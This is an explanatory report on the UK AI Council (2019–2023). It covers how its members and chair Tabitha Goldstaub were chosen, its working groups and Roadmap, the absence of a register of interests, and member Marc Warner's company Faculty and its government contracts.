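# The UK AI Council, 2019–2023: its members, how they were chosen, and Tabitha Goldstaub's role as chair

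## What the AI Council was and how its members were appointed

The AI Council was a committee of outside experts that advised the British government on artificial intelligence from 2019 to 2023. It was non-statutory, so ministers could set it up, appoint its members and close it without an Act of Parliament. Its members worked in companies, universities and public bodies, and were unpaid. Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur, was chair throughout. The business and energy department (BEIS) and the digital and culture department (DCMS) sponsored the Council. The Office for AI, a unit the two departments ran jointly, served as its secretariat, arranging and minuting the meetings. The Council last met on 21 June 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page.

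### From recommendation to first meeting

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, later Facebook's vice president of AI, proposed the council in a review of the British AI industry. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists eighteen measures, including a UK AI Council "to help coordinate and grow AI in the UK". The list covers the council in one sentence and does not specify who should sit on it or who should choose its members.

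Six months later, ministers adopted it in the *AI Sector Deal* of April 2018, the UK government's agreement with industry worth up to £0.95 billion. They promised a council of "leading figures from industry and academia with ministerial representation". It was to advise and to oversee the deal, and the government compared it to existing partnerships in the car industry and professional services. The rules of the council that eventually met provide for independent members, occasional attendance by ministers, and an advisory role, with no mention of overseeing the deal. The change mattered for appointments because, while it is natural for ministers to approach an industry's leading figures directly when forming a partnership, they owe the public more of an explanation of how they chose a committee they present as independent.

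Under the deal, the Council was due to hold its first meeting in the second quarter of 2018. The Digital Secretary, Matt Hancock, named Goldstaub as chair that June, in a UK government press release headed *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*. On 16 May 2019 his successor, Jeremy Wright, announced 21 members at a technology summit in Paris, and the UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council* listed their names. In a progress report that month, *AI Sector Deal* (2019), the UK government promised a first meeting by the summer. The Council first met on 9 September 2019, more than fourteen months after the planned quarter ended.

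Sixteen of the 22 people on the Council, counting the chair, came to Church House in Westminster that afternoon, along with a minister and ten officials. According to the minutes, headed *Artificial Intelligence Council* (2019), members had received two papers in advance, a "Framework" and a "Ways of Working", and approved both after hearing an overview. Ministers also approved the Framework, which is now known as the terms of reference. It includes rules on how members are appointed and how long they may serve, which the members approved after they had already been appointed, four months after the government had announced their names.

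### The terms of reference

Under the AI Council's terms of reference, the secretaries of state at BEIS and DCMS invite the chair, and then the chair and the secretaries of state invite the members. The document doesn't set the number of seats or the criteria for judging candidates, and it neither requires nor rules out advertising the positions. Members were to keep up a dialogue between industry, academia and government, advise on the responsible adoption of AI, share research expertise, watch for new technologies, and work on public perception.

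Under the Council's rules, members sat "in a personal and voluntary capacity" and did not represent their employers. They could not send deputies, because the invitation went to the person rather than to their company or university. Ministers did not always keep to this distinction. In August 2020 the science minister, Solloway (2020), told a House of Lords committee in a letter that the Council had "representatives across the Private Sector, Public Sector and Academia". The wording may have been loose, but a reader of the letter would have thought that members represented those sectors.

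A term lasts up to three years, with a presumption that nobody serves more than two terms. A minister, Scully (2023), cited the three-year limit in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* when answering a parliamentary question about why the Council had closed. During a term, the chair and the Office for AI regularly review whether members are engaged and whether the Council has the expertise that new priorities require. The terms of reference do not specify who grants a second term or on what grounds, and they contain no procedure for removing members. They were due for review by May 2022, three years after the first members were announced.

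Members had to attend "the majority of Council meetings (minimum two a year)", but the Council was to meet quarterly, so the stated minimum was only half the meetings. Members were expected to commit about two days a quarter, including half a day for the meeting itself.

The AI Council's rules require members to follow the Seven Principles of Public Life, the general code for people in British public office, under which they declare and resolve any private interests. Members may not use information from the Council for personal gain, or use it to try to promote their own interests or those of connected people and firms. But the terms of reference set up no public register of interests and ask for no declaration before appointment. The secretariat publishes a summary of each meeting without attributing remarks to anyone, except where a conflict of interest needs recording. Outsiders would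 therefore have had very little evidence for checking whether a member had steered a discussion towards their own business.

The chair was the Council's main spokesperson. Other members who received a media request on the Council's behalf were to pass it to the secretariat where possible, and members who spoke for themselves had to make clear that their view was not necessarily the Council's. Ministers from both departments were to attend at least once a year, and the relevant department was to answer any recommendation at the following meeting. Because the rules also gave the chair a role in choosing and reviewing members and a veto over which outsiders came to meetings, how ministers chose the chair mattered a good deal.

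### Whether the government advertised any post

There is no public record of how the UK government chose Goldstaub as chair. The June 2018 press release describes her career but not the selection process. The government gave slightly more detail about the members. In a note to editors, it wrote that, after "wide engagement across industry, academia and the public sector", Goldstaub had worked with the Digital Secretary, the Business Secretary and the Office for AI to bring the members together. "Wide engagement" could mean that officials asked dozens of organisations for names, or that they sought views on what the Council should do. The note mentions no advertisement, application form or interview panel.

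The omission matters more because the department did publish such details for a sister body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised on the ethical use of data. DCMS announced the Centre's board in November 2018 in *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. According to the notes to that release, the board was chosen through "a fair and open competition run by the department during the summer". The same notes describe the AI Council and its chair without mentioning a competition. Two people chosen for the Centre's board through that competition, Patricia Hodgson and Kriti Sharma, later joined the Council, apparently by invitation.

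Ministers probably filled every founding seat by invitation. The seats may have been advertised, but nothing in the announcements suggests that they were.

It is also doubtful that British rules required a competition. The UK government's *Direct appointments* (2022) defines a direct appointment as a minister's appointment to a non-statutory office, usually short-term and advisory. The Council fits that definition fairly well, but it fits badly with the government's newer *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), which describes these roles as generally short-term, non-recurring and very specific in scope. A Council member could serve six years on a remit ranging from research to public opinion. The other category in the guidance is the public appointment. Ministers generally fill these posts by open competition if the Commissioner for Public Appointments, an independent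 regulator, oversees them; otherwise the process may vary. Neither document names the Council, and both were published after it was founded.

In 2019 the public could not look up the procedure for direct appointments. Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament in *Ministers* that the government first published its guidance on them on 30 October 2025 and had relied until then on an internal desk note. The Committee on Standards in Public Life agreed with a former Commissioner, Peter Riddell, that unregulated appointments in general need greater transparency. It said so in *CSPL submission to PACAC on NEDs*, its evidence to a parliamentary committee about the outside directors on departments' boards.

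### Invitation and open call

While the British government was looking for members, the European Commission was filling a comparable body by the opposite method. It opened applications for its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence on 9 March 2018 and closed them a month later (European Commission, 2018). The *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* listed the selection criteria, including relevant experience in AI or in fields such as law, ethics and economics. People could apply as individuals in a personal capacity or as individuals representing an interest shared by several organisations. Organisations could also apply, and then named their own representatives. Anyone applying in a personal capacity first had to file a declaration of interests, which officials assessed for conflicts.

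The European Commission received nearly 500 applications. It appointed 52 experts on 14 June and scheduled their first meeting for 27 June, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

Inviting the AI Council's members did not make it start sooner, although people who defend invitation usually begin with speed, since there are no advertisements to draft or applications to read and a minister can settle the matter with a few telephone calls. The European Commission planned to take 110 days from opening applications to a first meeting, whereas Britain took about fifteen months from naming a chair to a first meeting. Within Britain, DCMS ran a competition for the ethics centre's board in the summer of 2018 and announced that board six months before the Council's members. Other things may have delayed the Council, as the Office for AI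 was new and the Digital Secretary changed along the way.

Seniority is the better argument for inviting members directly. The head of a national institute may not want to fill in a selection form and risk a public rejection, and will find it harder to refuse a secretary of state. The Council's first list did include the chief executives of the Alan Turing Institute and of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, as well as the executive vice chair of Mastercard. But open methods also drew senior people. The ethics centre's competition recruited a former chair of Ofcom, the communications regulator, and Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) lists Google, IBM, BMW and Santander among the organisations in the Commission's group. Two of those three Council members sent apologies for its first meeting. One meeting proves little, but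 a committee of very busy people who may not send deputies is bound to have absences.

An open call lets outsiders see more of how members are chosen. The European Commission published its criteria, and anyone can work out that roughly one in ten applicants succeeded. No such figure exists for the Council, so nobody outside government can tell how many people ministers considered or how many declined. An open call also gives a chance to people whom ministers and their advisers have never met. The Commission named trade unions, consumer organisations and religious organisations among those eligible, and undertook to seek a balance of gender, age and geographic origin among the individuals it appointed. An invited list can be as varied, but only if the few people drawing it up know where to find such candidates or make a point of asking.

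The Commission's open call still left officials wide discretion over who got in. The Commission had planned for up to 30 members and ended with 52, a large number for any committee that has to agree on a text. The order of appointments may matter more than the size. Under the call, officials would appoint the chair from among the members, on the group's recommendation. In Britain the chair was appointed first and helped to choose the rest, which makes for a team that can work together but whose members partly owe their seats to the chair.

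The United States later used a method between the two. In the Federal Register's *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021), the government asked the public for names and let people nominate themselves. The Secretary of Commerce then chose the members. The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed 27 people and set their first meeting, open to the public by webcast, for 4 May 2022, just under eight months after the call. The American rules otherwise look similar to the British ones, with unpaid seats, three-year terms and normally no more than two terms in a row. The British government could have asked the public for names without changing the Council's terms of reference, because the secretaries of state would still have issued the invitations and the chair would still have had a say in them.

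## Tabitha Goldstaub as chair

Goldstaub was about 31 when ministers named her chair, and had made her career in internet companies. She went to art college and then to the London College of Communication, where she began designing websites. She told Metcalf, in *Conversations at Scarfes Bar*, an interview from about 2021, that she was "far too dyslexic to learn coding". After graduating she joined T5m, an online television network, and at 24 she founded Rightster with its chief executive, Charlie Muirhead. Rightster distributed video over the internet, and the UK government described it as the largest company of its kind outside the United States. It floated for £20.4 million two years after it was founded. Several biographies date the flotation to 2011, which looks too early because she turned 24 in December 2010 at the earliest. According to Brummell's *Future force* (2021), another interview,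 she had not yet turned 35 in December 2021.

Her next company, CognitionX, ran an online platform where businesses could find information about AI and reach experts. It also ran CogX, which began as small dinners for people who wanted to understand AI and grew into a festival attended by more than 100,000 people in person or online. This work prepared her to chair an unpaid committee, since she already knew many people in AI and had experience persuading busy people to attend.

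### Chair and Business Champion

In June 2018 the UK government described the planned Council as "a new industry body" to increase growth in the AI sector and spread AI to other sectors. Goldstaub, an entrepreneur, was a natural choice to lead such a body. The Council became a committee of independent members only after she had become chair.

On the same day, ministers made Goldstaub the government's AI Business Champion. The post was part of the AI and Data Grand Challenge, one of four long-term goals in the industrial strategy of the time. Wendy Hall became Skills Champion, and the two were to work with ministers, engage industry and publicise the challenge.

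Goldstaub said that day that she was passionate about "the rapid and responsible adoption of this cutting-edge technology". She said Britain could increase innovation and funding by concentrating on skills, data ethics and diversity. When ministers announced the members in May 2019, she again spoke of growth and responsible adoption, and asked for open dialogue between industry, academia and the public sector. So before the Council met, she had already come out in favour of adopting AI quickly. Ministers shared this view, so her appointment made sense, but it also meant that the Council would start by asking how to spread AI and might give less time to where AI should not be used.

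The two posts were also an awkward fit, because a champion promotes a government programme, while the chair of an independent committee has to tell ministers when a programme is going wrong. The Council's own rules made the two roles harder to separate by including raising the profile of the Grand Challenge among its tasks.

### The working groups

At the first meeting, in September 2019, Goldstaub told members that she wanted the Council to help with large national problems such as climate change and inequality. They then agreed on three narrower themes: data, skills, and "narrative and perception", meaning how the public hears about AI and what it thinks of it. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2019), these themes were distilled from ideas collected in individual meetings with members over the summer. The minutes do not record who held those meetings, which may have been Goldstaub,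 officials, or both. Health became the common aim across all three themes because the government was pressing for it.

Each theme had a working group, led by members and open to outsiders. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor, and Martin Tisné of Luminate led the data group, and Hall led the skills group. At the December meeting, Goldstaub reported that more than 500 people and organisations had answered a public call to contribute. The meeting was informal because of the general election. Officials only listened and took notes, and members spent the time in workshops on the three themes (AI Council, 2019).

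By March 2020 the groups had made little progress. The AI Council (2020) heard that the data group had run a survey on data sharing with the Open Data Institute, and that the replies largely matched existing research. The skills group was about to start a project on diversity, and the narratives group was still refining its questionnaire. According to the AI Council's *Covid-19* (2020), the Council responded to the pandemic by pausing all three groups at the end of March and meeting weekly to advise on matters such as finance for AI start-ups. It returned to its quarterly schedule in June.

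The Council intended to restart the groups, but the later minutes contain no progress reports from them. Goldstaub and her colleagues attracted 500 volunteers, but it is unclear whether the Council ever gave most of them anything to do beyond filling in surveys.

### From consultations to the Roadmap

The Council's best-known work, the AI Roadmap of January 2021, grew out of a meeting on 11 June 2020. Goldstaub opened the meeting by telling members that people were looking to the Council "to do important things for the nation", and asked them to agree new priorities. The agenda then included three opportunities for members to comment on other people's plans.

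Officials presented the government's research and development strategy, and members concluded that they needed their own vision before they could say much about it. Goldstaub then raised a House of Commons inquiry into a proposed research funding agency. Members returned to the idea of a vision and decided to answer the inquiry individually. When she asked how the Council might respond collectively to the economic recovery, they settled on a vision with a roadmap.

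On this evidence, the decision was more the members' than the chair's. The AI Council credited it to them collectively, and Goldstaub put forward the consultations that they turned down. But the minutes leave most remarks unattributed, so she may have argued for the Roadmap too. She had also presented the meeting as a choice about where to spend the Council's time, and she let the members decide.

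In December Goldstaub thanked members for their work on the draft Roadmap, which followed more than 50 meetings with people in the AI community. She told them that early readers had reacted well and that the document was already influencing policy (AI Council, 2020). She was likely to be generous about it, since she was speaking to the people who wrote it, but two months after it was published, ministers promised a national AI strategy. In September 2021 an official told the council that the Roadmap had supplied valuable recommendations for that strategy (AI Council, 2021).

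Goldstaub and the members continued the outside consultation while officials wrote the strategy. Members led round tables, which she reported on to the council in May (AI Council, 2021). A survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, drew over 400 responses that summer.

The outcomes of her other initiatives are less clear. In September 2020, just after officials had told the Council about AI technologies with both civilian and military uses, she suggested a security sub-group so that members could act earlier on such issues (AI Council, 2020). No later minutes mention the sub-group, although members later advised the Ministry of Defence on its AI strategy and commented on new powers over foreign investment. In April 2023 she agreed to gather a smaller group of members to discuss questions from the government's white paper on AI regulation (AI Council, 2023).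 The Council met once more, and the minutes of that meeting do not mention whether the group had met.

Goldstaub attended all thirteen minuted meetings, as did Hall, Paul Clarke and Rachel Dunscombe. The Council kept to its quarterly schedule in 2020 but then met less often, with minutes for only three meetings in 2021 and two in 2022. In April 2022 Goldstaub gave the Council a summary of an informal discussion it had held three weeks earlier on the government's AI Action Plan (AI Council, 2022).

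### Her book and interviews

While she was chair, Goldstaub published *How To Talk To Robots: A Girls' Guide to a Future Dominated by AI*, which Apple Books dates to 29 October 2020. It is a primer for women who know little about AI and includes interviews with women such as the mathematician Hannah Fry. The idea came from a talk she gave to creative women in 2018. According to statistics from that time reported by Brummell, 1.5 million people in England were at risk of losing their jobs to AI, and 70 per cent of them were women.

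In both interviews, Goldstaub argued that AI makes existing sexism worse. Mostly male teams build the systems, she said, and the data is "skewed towards men". To counter this, she wanted more women to use the technology and question it. She told Metcalf that people have a legal right to an explanation and to know what data platforms hold on them, and that schools should teach AI. She said AI was "inescapable", so people should get it working for them.

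These are much the same views she stated in 2018, though diversity is now central, and they are consistent with the Council's work on skills. Neither interview covers the Council's advice to ministers in any detail, although she was its main spokesperson.

### A founder in the chair

The case for Goldstaub as chair is that she could reach people in industry and research, and an unpaid advisory committee depends on such people being willing to give it their time. The response to the Council's calls and surveys suggests that they were. A professor might have had more authority on the technology, but the Council already had that in Hall.

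The case against her is that she stood to gain from the role. CognitionX gave companies access to AI experts, so a government drive to get more companies using AI could be expected to bring it customers. The chair also regularly met ministers and leading researchers, who are useful contacts for anyone running a large AI festival. These potential benefits are a reason to want disclosure, but they are not evidence that she favoured her company.

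The Council had no public register of interests, so outsiders could look for conflicts only in the minutes. None of the thirteen sets records one for Goldstaub or anyone else. Perhaps none arose, or perhaps members declared them privately. It is also unclear whether the government funded or sponsored CognitionX or CogX while she was chair. The official pages about the Council do not cover this, and nothing in them suggests that the company benefited from her post. A public register would have let anyone check, and would also have protected Goldstaub.

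Goldstaub became less involved with CogX towards the end of her term. The Bennett School's *Tabitha Goldstaub*, a Cambridge University biography from her time as chair, describes her as the festival's co-founder and "now a friend supporting the company's event". It does not specify when her role changed or whether she kept a financial stake.

Goldstaub held other posts while she chaired the Council. The UK government's *Digital Economy Council* page lists her as "CogX and AI Council Chair" among the members of that separate advisory committee, which the Digital Secretary chaired. According to a profile by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, she also advised the Alan Turing Institute and chaired the advisory board of an Ada project on health inequalities. Both institutes produced joint publications with the Council. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in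 a field as small as British AI policy. The profile also lists a seat on the board of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, which is more awkward than the festival. A trade association puts its members' case to government, and Goldstaub was chairing a committee that ministers presented as independent. The Council's rules did not forbid this, but ministers could have asked her to choose between the two posts.

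### Five years in the post

Goldstaub was chair from June 2018 to June 2023, longer than one three-year term. Her first term ended in June 2021 if it began with the announcement, or in September 2022 if it began with the first meeting. Either way, she needed a second term, but neither the minutes nor the government's announcements record one. Ministers may have renewed her appointment privately, and the rules allowed it, but nobody outside government can tell whether they considered anyone else or reviewed her performance.

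In its minutes for 27 September 2022, the AI Council (2022) listed Goldstaub as "UK AI Business Champion, CogX" and left out the word "chair". This was probably a slip, since the same minutes record "the Chair" welcoming everyone, and she appears under that title again the following April. At the last meeting, according to the AI Council (2023), the Secretary of State thanked her for her work and members joined in.

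### After the Council

By then she had also become executive director of Innovate Cambridge, which promotes research and business in the region, and she held the post while still chairing the Council. The University of Cambridge, Cambridge Enterprise and another partner launched Innovate Cambridge in September 2022, and Cambridge Enterprise announced her appointment. Kathryn Chapman succeeded her in 2024, as UKTN's *Innovate Cambridge appoints new executive director* (2024) reported that August. In Cambridge Enterprise's *Innovate Cambridge appoints Kathryn Chapman*, Innovate Cambridge's founding partner credited Goldstaub's leadership with helping to secure three more years of funding.

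After the Council closed, she joined the board of Luminate, the philanthropic organisation where Tisné had been managing director. She has received an MBE for services to AI, according to Constellation Research's *Tabitha Goldstaub*.

Goldstaub's biographies disagree about her current roles because several still carry old job titles. The heading of CSaP's *Tabitha Goldstaub*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists her as a non-executive director of Innovate Cambridge, but the text below it still describes her as running the organisation. The heading agrees with Intro's *Tabitha Goldstaub*, an undated profile on a booking site, which lists her on the boards of Innovate Cambridge, Luminate and the Cambridge Pledge. Intro's profile also lists her as co-founder of Lichen AI, a company that uses automation to help businesses work out what an AI system should do before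 they build it.

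## The 2019 members and the interests they came from

On 16 May 2019 ministers announced the 21 people who would sit alongside Goldstaub. The table gives the post the government listed for each person that day. The government did not group members by interest, so the grouping here is a judgement about which interest each person's main job belonged to.

| Member | Post in May 2019 | Group |
|---|---|---|
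| Pete Burnap | Professor of data science and cybersecurity, Cardiff University | University |
| Wendy Hall | Professor of computer science, University of Southampton | University |
| Nick Jennings | Vice-provost for research and enterprise, Imperial College | University |
| David Lane | Professor and founding director, Edinburgh Centre for Robotics | University |
| Neil Lawrence | Professor, University of Sheffield; director of machine learning, Amazon | University |
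| Máire O'Neill | Principal investigator in secure information technologies, Queen's University Belfast | University |
| Claire Craig | Chief science policy officer, Royal Society | Public or research body |
| Rachel Dunscombe | Chief executive, NHS Digital Academy | Public or research body |
| Patricia Hodgson | Board member, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Public or research body |
| Adrian Smith | Director and chief executive, Alan Turing Institute | Public or research body |
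| Mark Walport | Chief executive, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Public or research body |
| Alice Webb | Director for children's and education, BBC | Public or research body |
| Chris Bishop | Director, Microsoft Research Lab, Cambridge | Large company |
| Ann Cairns | Executive vice chair, Mastercard | Large company |
| Paul Clarke | Chief technology officer, Ocado | Large company |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder, DeepMind | Large company |
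| Alice Bentinck | Co-founder, Entrepreneur First | Start-up or investor |
| Tabitha Goldstaub (chair) | Co-founder, CognitionX | Start-up or investor |
| Priya Lakhani | Founder, CENTURY Tech | Start-up or investor |
| Marc Warner | Chief executive, Faculty | Start-up or investor |
| Kriti Sharma | Founder, AI for Good | Charity or philanthropy |
| Martin Tisné | Managing director, Luminate | Charity or philanthropy |

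On this count, universities had six seats, public or research bodies six, large companies four, start-ups and investors four, and charities and philanthropy two. Business people held only eight of the 22 seats, although ministers had first planned the council as a partnership with industry.

Some members are hard to classify. Lawrence was both a Sheffield professor and a director at Amazon, and counting him under Amazon would give business nine seats and universities five. The AI Council (2019) listed him only under Sheffield in the minutes of its first meeting. With Lawrence at Amazon, Bishop at Microsoft and Suleyman at DeepMind, which Google owned, three of the largest American technology companies had a senior employee on the Council when ministers announced it, but a reader of the minutes would have spotted only two of them.

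Craig had moved from the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to an Oxford college by that first meeting, so another seat belongs with the universities. Hodgson's listed post was a seat on another government advisory board. The Council was also more academic than these groups suggest, since eight of the 22 members were professors, including Smith at the Turing Institute and Bishop at Microsoft.

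### Who was on the list and who was missing

Women held 11 of the 22 seats. They were four of the six members from public and research bodies and three of the four from start-ups and investors, but only two of the six from universities and one of the four from large companies.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had one member each, all academics: Lane in Edinburgh, Burnap in Cardiff and O'Neill in Belfast.

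Nobody on the list worked for a trade union or a consumer body, both of which the European Commission had invited to apply for its own expert group. In its announcement, the government referred to leaders from "business, academia and data privacy organisations", yet none of the 22 posts was at an organisation devoted mainly to data privacy. The gap was awkward because the government's page about the Council listed "tackling negative perceptions" of AI, in order to boost confidence in it, among the main areas of focus. People who answer to workers or consumers could have told the other members where those perceptions came from, and whether some were justified.

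Ministers expected the Council to encourage "a much wider representation of experts" to work on topics such as ethics, skills and diversity, according to the announcement. That task fell to the short-lived working groups.

The trade press largely repeated the government's account of the appointments. ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* and Computer Weekly's *UK government boosts AI Council with new appointments* both quoted ministers at length and quoted no critics. Sue Daley of techUK welcomed the appointments in the government's own release. She also said that none of government, industry, academia and civil society could realise AI's potential alone. Of these four groups, civil society was the least well represented on the council.

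Alice Bentinck held a seat on the Council. She and Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that backs new technology founders. Clifford, who later advised the government on AI, does not appear on the 2019 list, on the last published list of members or in any of the thirteen sets of minutes, and the rules did not let him attend in Bentinck's place. Anyone who remembers him as a member may be thinking of the firm, which he co-founded in 2011 and ran throughout the Council's life, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford steps down as Entrepreneur First CEO to focus on AI*.

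### Marc Warner and Faculty

Of all the members, Warner had the most obvious reason to declare an interest. His company, Faculty, sold AI services to the government that the Council advised. *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025), published in The Guardian, reports that Faculty resells other companies' AI models, notably OpenAI's, rather than developing its own, and advises public bodies and businesses on how to use them. Faculty was therefore likely to benefit if the Council advised ministers that departments should adopt more AI. The conduct rules barred members from using the Council to promote their own firms.

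Faculty was a government supplier before Warner joined the council. Under its earlier name, Advanced Skills Initiative, it won a £250,000 contract on 21 December 2018 to review how government was adopting AI. According to Contracts Finder (2019), the government's public database of contracts, any supplier could bid. The work ran from January to March 2019.

Faculty (2019) said that it worked with the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service, which runs shared online services for departments. The company reviewed where the government should invest in AI under the Sector Deal, then helped to produce a guide for civil servants. The government's progress report, *AI Sector Deal One Year On*, lists the review and the guide among the deal's achievements. A minister announced the guide on 10 June 2019 at Goldstaub's CogX festival, less than a month after Warner joined her Council.

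The Office for AI had thus worked with Faculty in the same period that it was helping ministers and Goldstaub find members. Officials can properly recommend someone whose work they know, and a company that had just surveyed AI across government had useful knowledge to offer an advisory committee. Warner should still have declared the interest on his first day. He may have done so, but no published document shows it.

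The next contract overlapped with his membership. From 13 February to 3 August 2020, Faculty provided "strategic support" to the AI Lab of NHSX, the unit then in charge of digital technology in the health service, for £930,000. Contracts Finder (2020) classes this as a purchase from a framework agreement, a list of pre-approved suppliers from which a buyer may choose directly or after a small competition. Health was the Council's common aim at the time. On 11 June, with the contract still running, members told Goldstaub how they had helped the government during the pandemic. The AI Council (2020) listed Warner among those present and recorded no interest. The award notice did not appear on Contracts Finder until 25 November, almost four months after the work had ended.

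The largest contract came directly from a sponsoring department, DCMS, which agreed on 11 January 2021 to pay Faculty £2,380,490, before tax, to work out how companies could get the data they needed to build tools against online harms. TED's *Online Harms Data Transformation* (2021), a notice in the European Union's tender database, shows an open competition with eight bids, in which price counted for 20 per cent of the marks. Less than six weeks before the award, a DCMS director general had briefed the Council on the department's work, with Warner present. The AI Council (2020) listed the subjects of that briefing, which included the data strategy and a new unit for digital markets but not online harms.

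The competition had eight bidders, which is fairly good evidence that Faculty won the work on its merits, and nothing in the minutes suggests that Warner heard anything that could have helped his company's bid. But the timing shows why committees ask for declarations. A declaration that Warner's company was bidding for DCMS work would have let the chair decide whether Warner should stay for the department's briefing.

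### The political links

Faculty's links to politicians drew more attention than Warner's seat on the council. Dominic Cummings, who by 2020 was the Prime Minister's chief adviser, had hired the company for Vote Leave, the 2016 campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. By May 2020 the company had won seven contracts from the government within a year and a half, according to a Guardian report that The New European cited. By then Lord Agnew, the minister who oversaw the Government Digital Service, owned £90,000 of shares in the company. Warner had also attended meetings of SAGE, the scientific group that advised ministers on the pandemic. Wikipedia's *Faculty (company)*, citing the same Guardian reporting, says his brother, Ben Warner, had gone to work with Cummings as a data scientist.

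That July The Guardian reported that Faculty's government contracts were worth £3 million and that Cummings's private consultancy had paid the company almost £260,000 over two years. Cummings and Faculty declined to say what the payments were for, according to The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*.

These links probably do not explain how Warner joined the Council. Theresa May's ministers appointed him in May 2019, and Cummings entered Downing Street only after she had left. The better criticism is that the Council's sponsors did not publish members' interests even though, by the summer of 2020, national newspapers were asking about Faculty's contracts. The minutes of the next meeting, that September, do not mention the subject.

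Faculty continued to win public contracts after the Council closed. On 5 September 2023, eleven weeks after the last meeting, it received a contract worth £487,325 as the only bidder. The buyer stated in its Find a Tender notice that, for technical reasons, only Faculty could supply the service. By January 2025 Faculty's government contracts were worth at least £26.6 million, according to official disclosures reported in Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*. A year later the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty and make Warner its chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Most of that growth came after Warner's time on the Council, and there is no evidence that his seat caused it.

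### The BBC interview

In June 2023 a BBC interview with Warner led to a different problem, over who speaks for a committee. In *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*, he discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as a human across essentially every task. He argued that humanity owes its position on the planet mainly to its intelligence, and that nobody can give a good scientific reason why building something as intelligent as humans, or more so, should be safe. He wanted, at the very least, strong limits on the computing power that developers could put into such systems. At some point, he said, "we may decide that enough is enough" and ban algorithms above a certain size. He thought governments should make that decision rather than technology companies.

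Warner wanted different kinds of AI to be treated differently. He thought narrow systems, such as those that translate text or look for cancers in medical images, could come under the same sort of rules as existing technology. Some people thought talk of AGI distracted from present problems such as biased recruitment tools, but he replied that one can want both cars and aeroplanes to be safe. He also rejected the worry that regulation would drive investors away, because he thought Britain could gain an advantage by being good at safety.

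It is hard to say whether the cap on computing power that Warner argued for would have served his business interest. Faculty described itself as OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products safely. A cap would have restricted developers like OpenAI first, so in that respect Warner was arguing against a partner's interest. But a company that sells safe implementation benefits when customers worry about safety. The BBC told its readers about the partnership and the scrutiny of Faculty's political connections, disclosing more than the Council's own publications did.

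The BBC introduced Warner as a member of "the government's AI Council" and called him a "government adviser" in the headline. The article does not include the disclaimer, required by the Council's rules, that his view was not necessarily the Council's. Warner may have given one that the BBC left out, as journalists often do, and the BBC attributed everything in the article to him personally.

Digital Watch, the next outlet to pick up the story, presented one member's opinion as the Council's business. Its headline was *UK's AI Council considers a ban of powerful AI systems*, and the line underneath repeated that the Council was discussing a ban. The text correctly attributed the views to Warner, but many people read only headlines.

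The published minutes do not support the headline. At the meeting on 26 April, about five weeks before the interview, members discussed regulation and the new Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government was setting up to work on the most capable AI models. At the AI Council's last meeting, on 21 June, members did discuss safety research. They thought Britain should try to influence AI technologies before companies released them, and they asked for better links between disciplines and better public understanding. Warner attended both meetings, and a ban does not appear in the minutes of either.

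In the same weeks, members' personal and corporate roles could be hard to separate. On the day the BBC published its story, Faculty, Warner's company, was among those whose representatives went to Downing Street to discuss AI risks and rules with Chloe Smith, the technology secretary. Later that month Smith attended the Council's last meeting, where Warner sat in a personal capacity. The rules treated these as separate conversations, but Smith was unlikely to forget in the second what she had heard from Faculty in the first. The Ditchley Foundation's biography *Dr Marc Warner* calls the Council "the Prime Minister's AI Council", although two other secretaries of state had set it up.

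### Interests in the minutes

None of the thirteen sets of minutes records a conflict of interest, although members' own organisations came up quite often.

The Alan Turing Institute, which Smith ran, is the clearest case. In September 2020 members broadly agreed that it should grow into a nationwide brand, according to the AI Council (2020). In May 2021 Goldstaub reported its offer to help with the Council's survey, and in September 2022 an official described the public money going to it. Of these three meetings, Smith attended only the one in May 2021. He missed most other meetings too, so his absences do not show that he was stepping aside from these discussions. The AI Council also recorded that in March 2020 the BBC, where Webb was a director, offered to sort the replies to a survey on public attitudes.

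Both offers look like favours to the Council, and neither needed more than a line in the minutes. Suggestions about policy are harder to judge. In April 2022 members proposed that the government's AI Action Plan should highlight uses of AI in fields such as education. The idea was sensible whoever suggested it. Lakhani, whose company sells an AI platform for education, was one of the eleven members present, but the Council did not record who made the suggestion.

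Warner's company, Faculty, is another example. In April 2023 the AI Council heard about the Foundation Model Taskforce and its first £100 million, and members offered their support. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, and Faculty has carried out tests for it since 2023, according to the Morning Star. Warner could not have known in April exactly what the new body would buy. But he ran a company that advised government on AI, and officials were describing a large new AI budget, so he could easily have declared an interest.

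The Council may have had an unpublished procedure, perhaps in its "Ways of Working" paper. According to the minutes of the first meeting, that paper was to be published, but it is not among the documents on the Council's official page. No freedom-of-information reply about members' interests appears to be public either.

Other advisory bodies had firmer rules. The Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the Prime Minister, requires its members to register their interests and keep their entries up to date. A member with a conflict must tell the chairs in advance and withdraw from the discussion. CST members' entries are online and list individual directorships and honorary fellowships. The UK government also published a register of interests for the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, on which Hodgson also sat. That register had columns for business interests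 and political activity.

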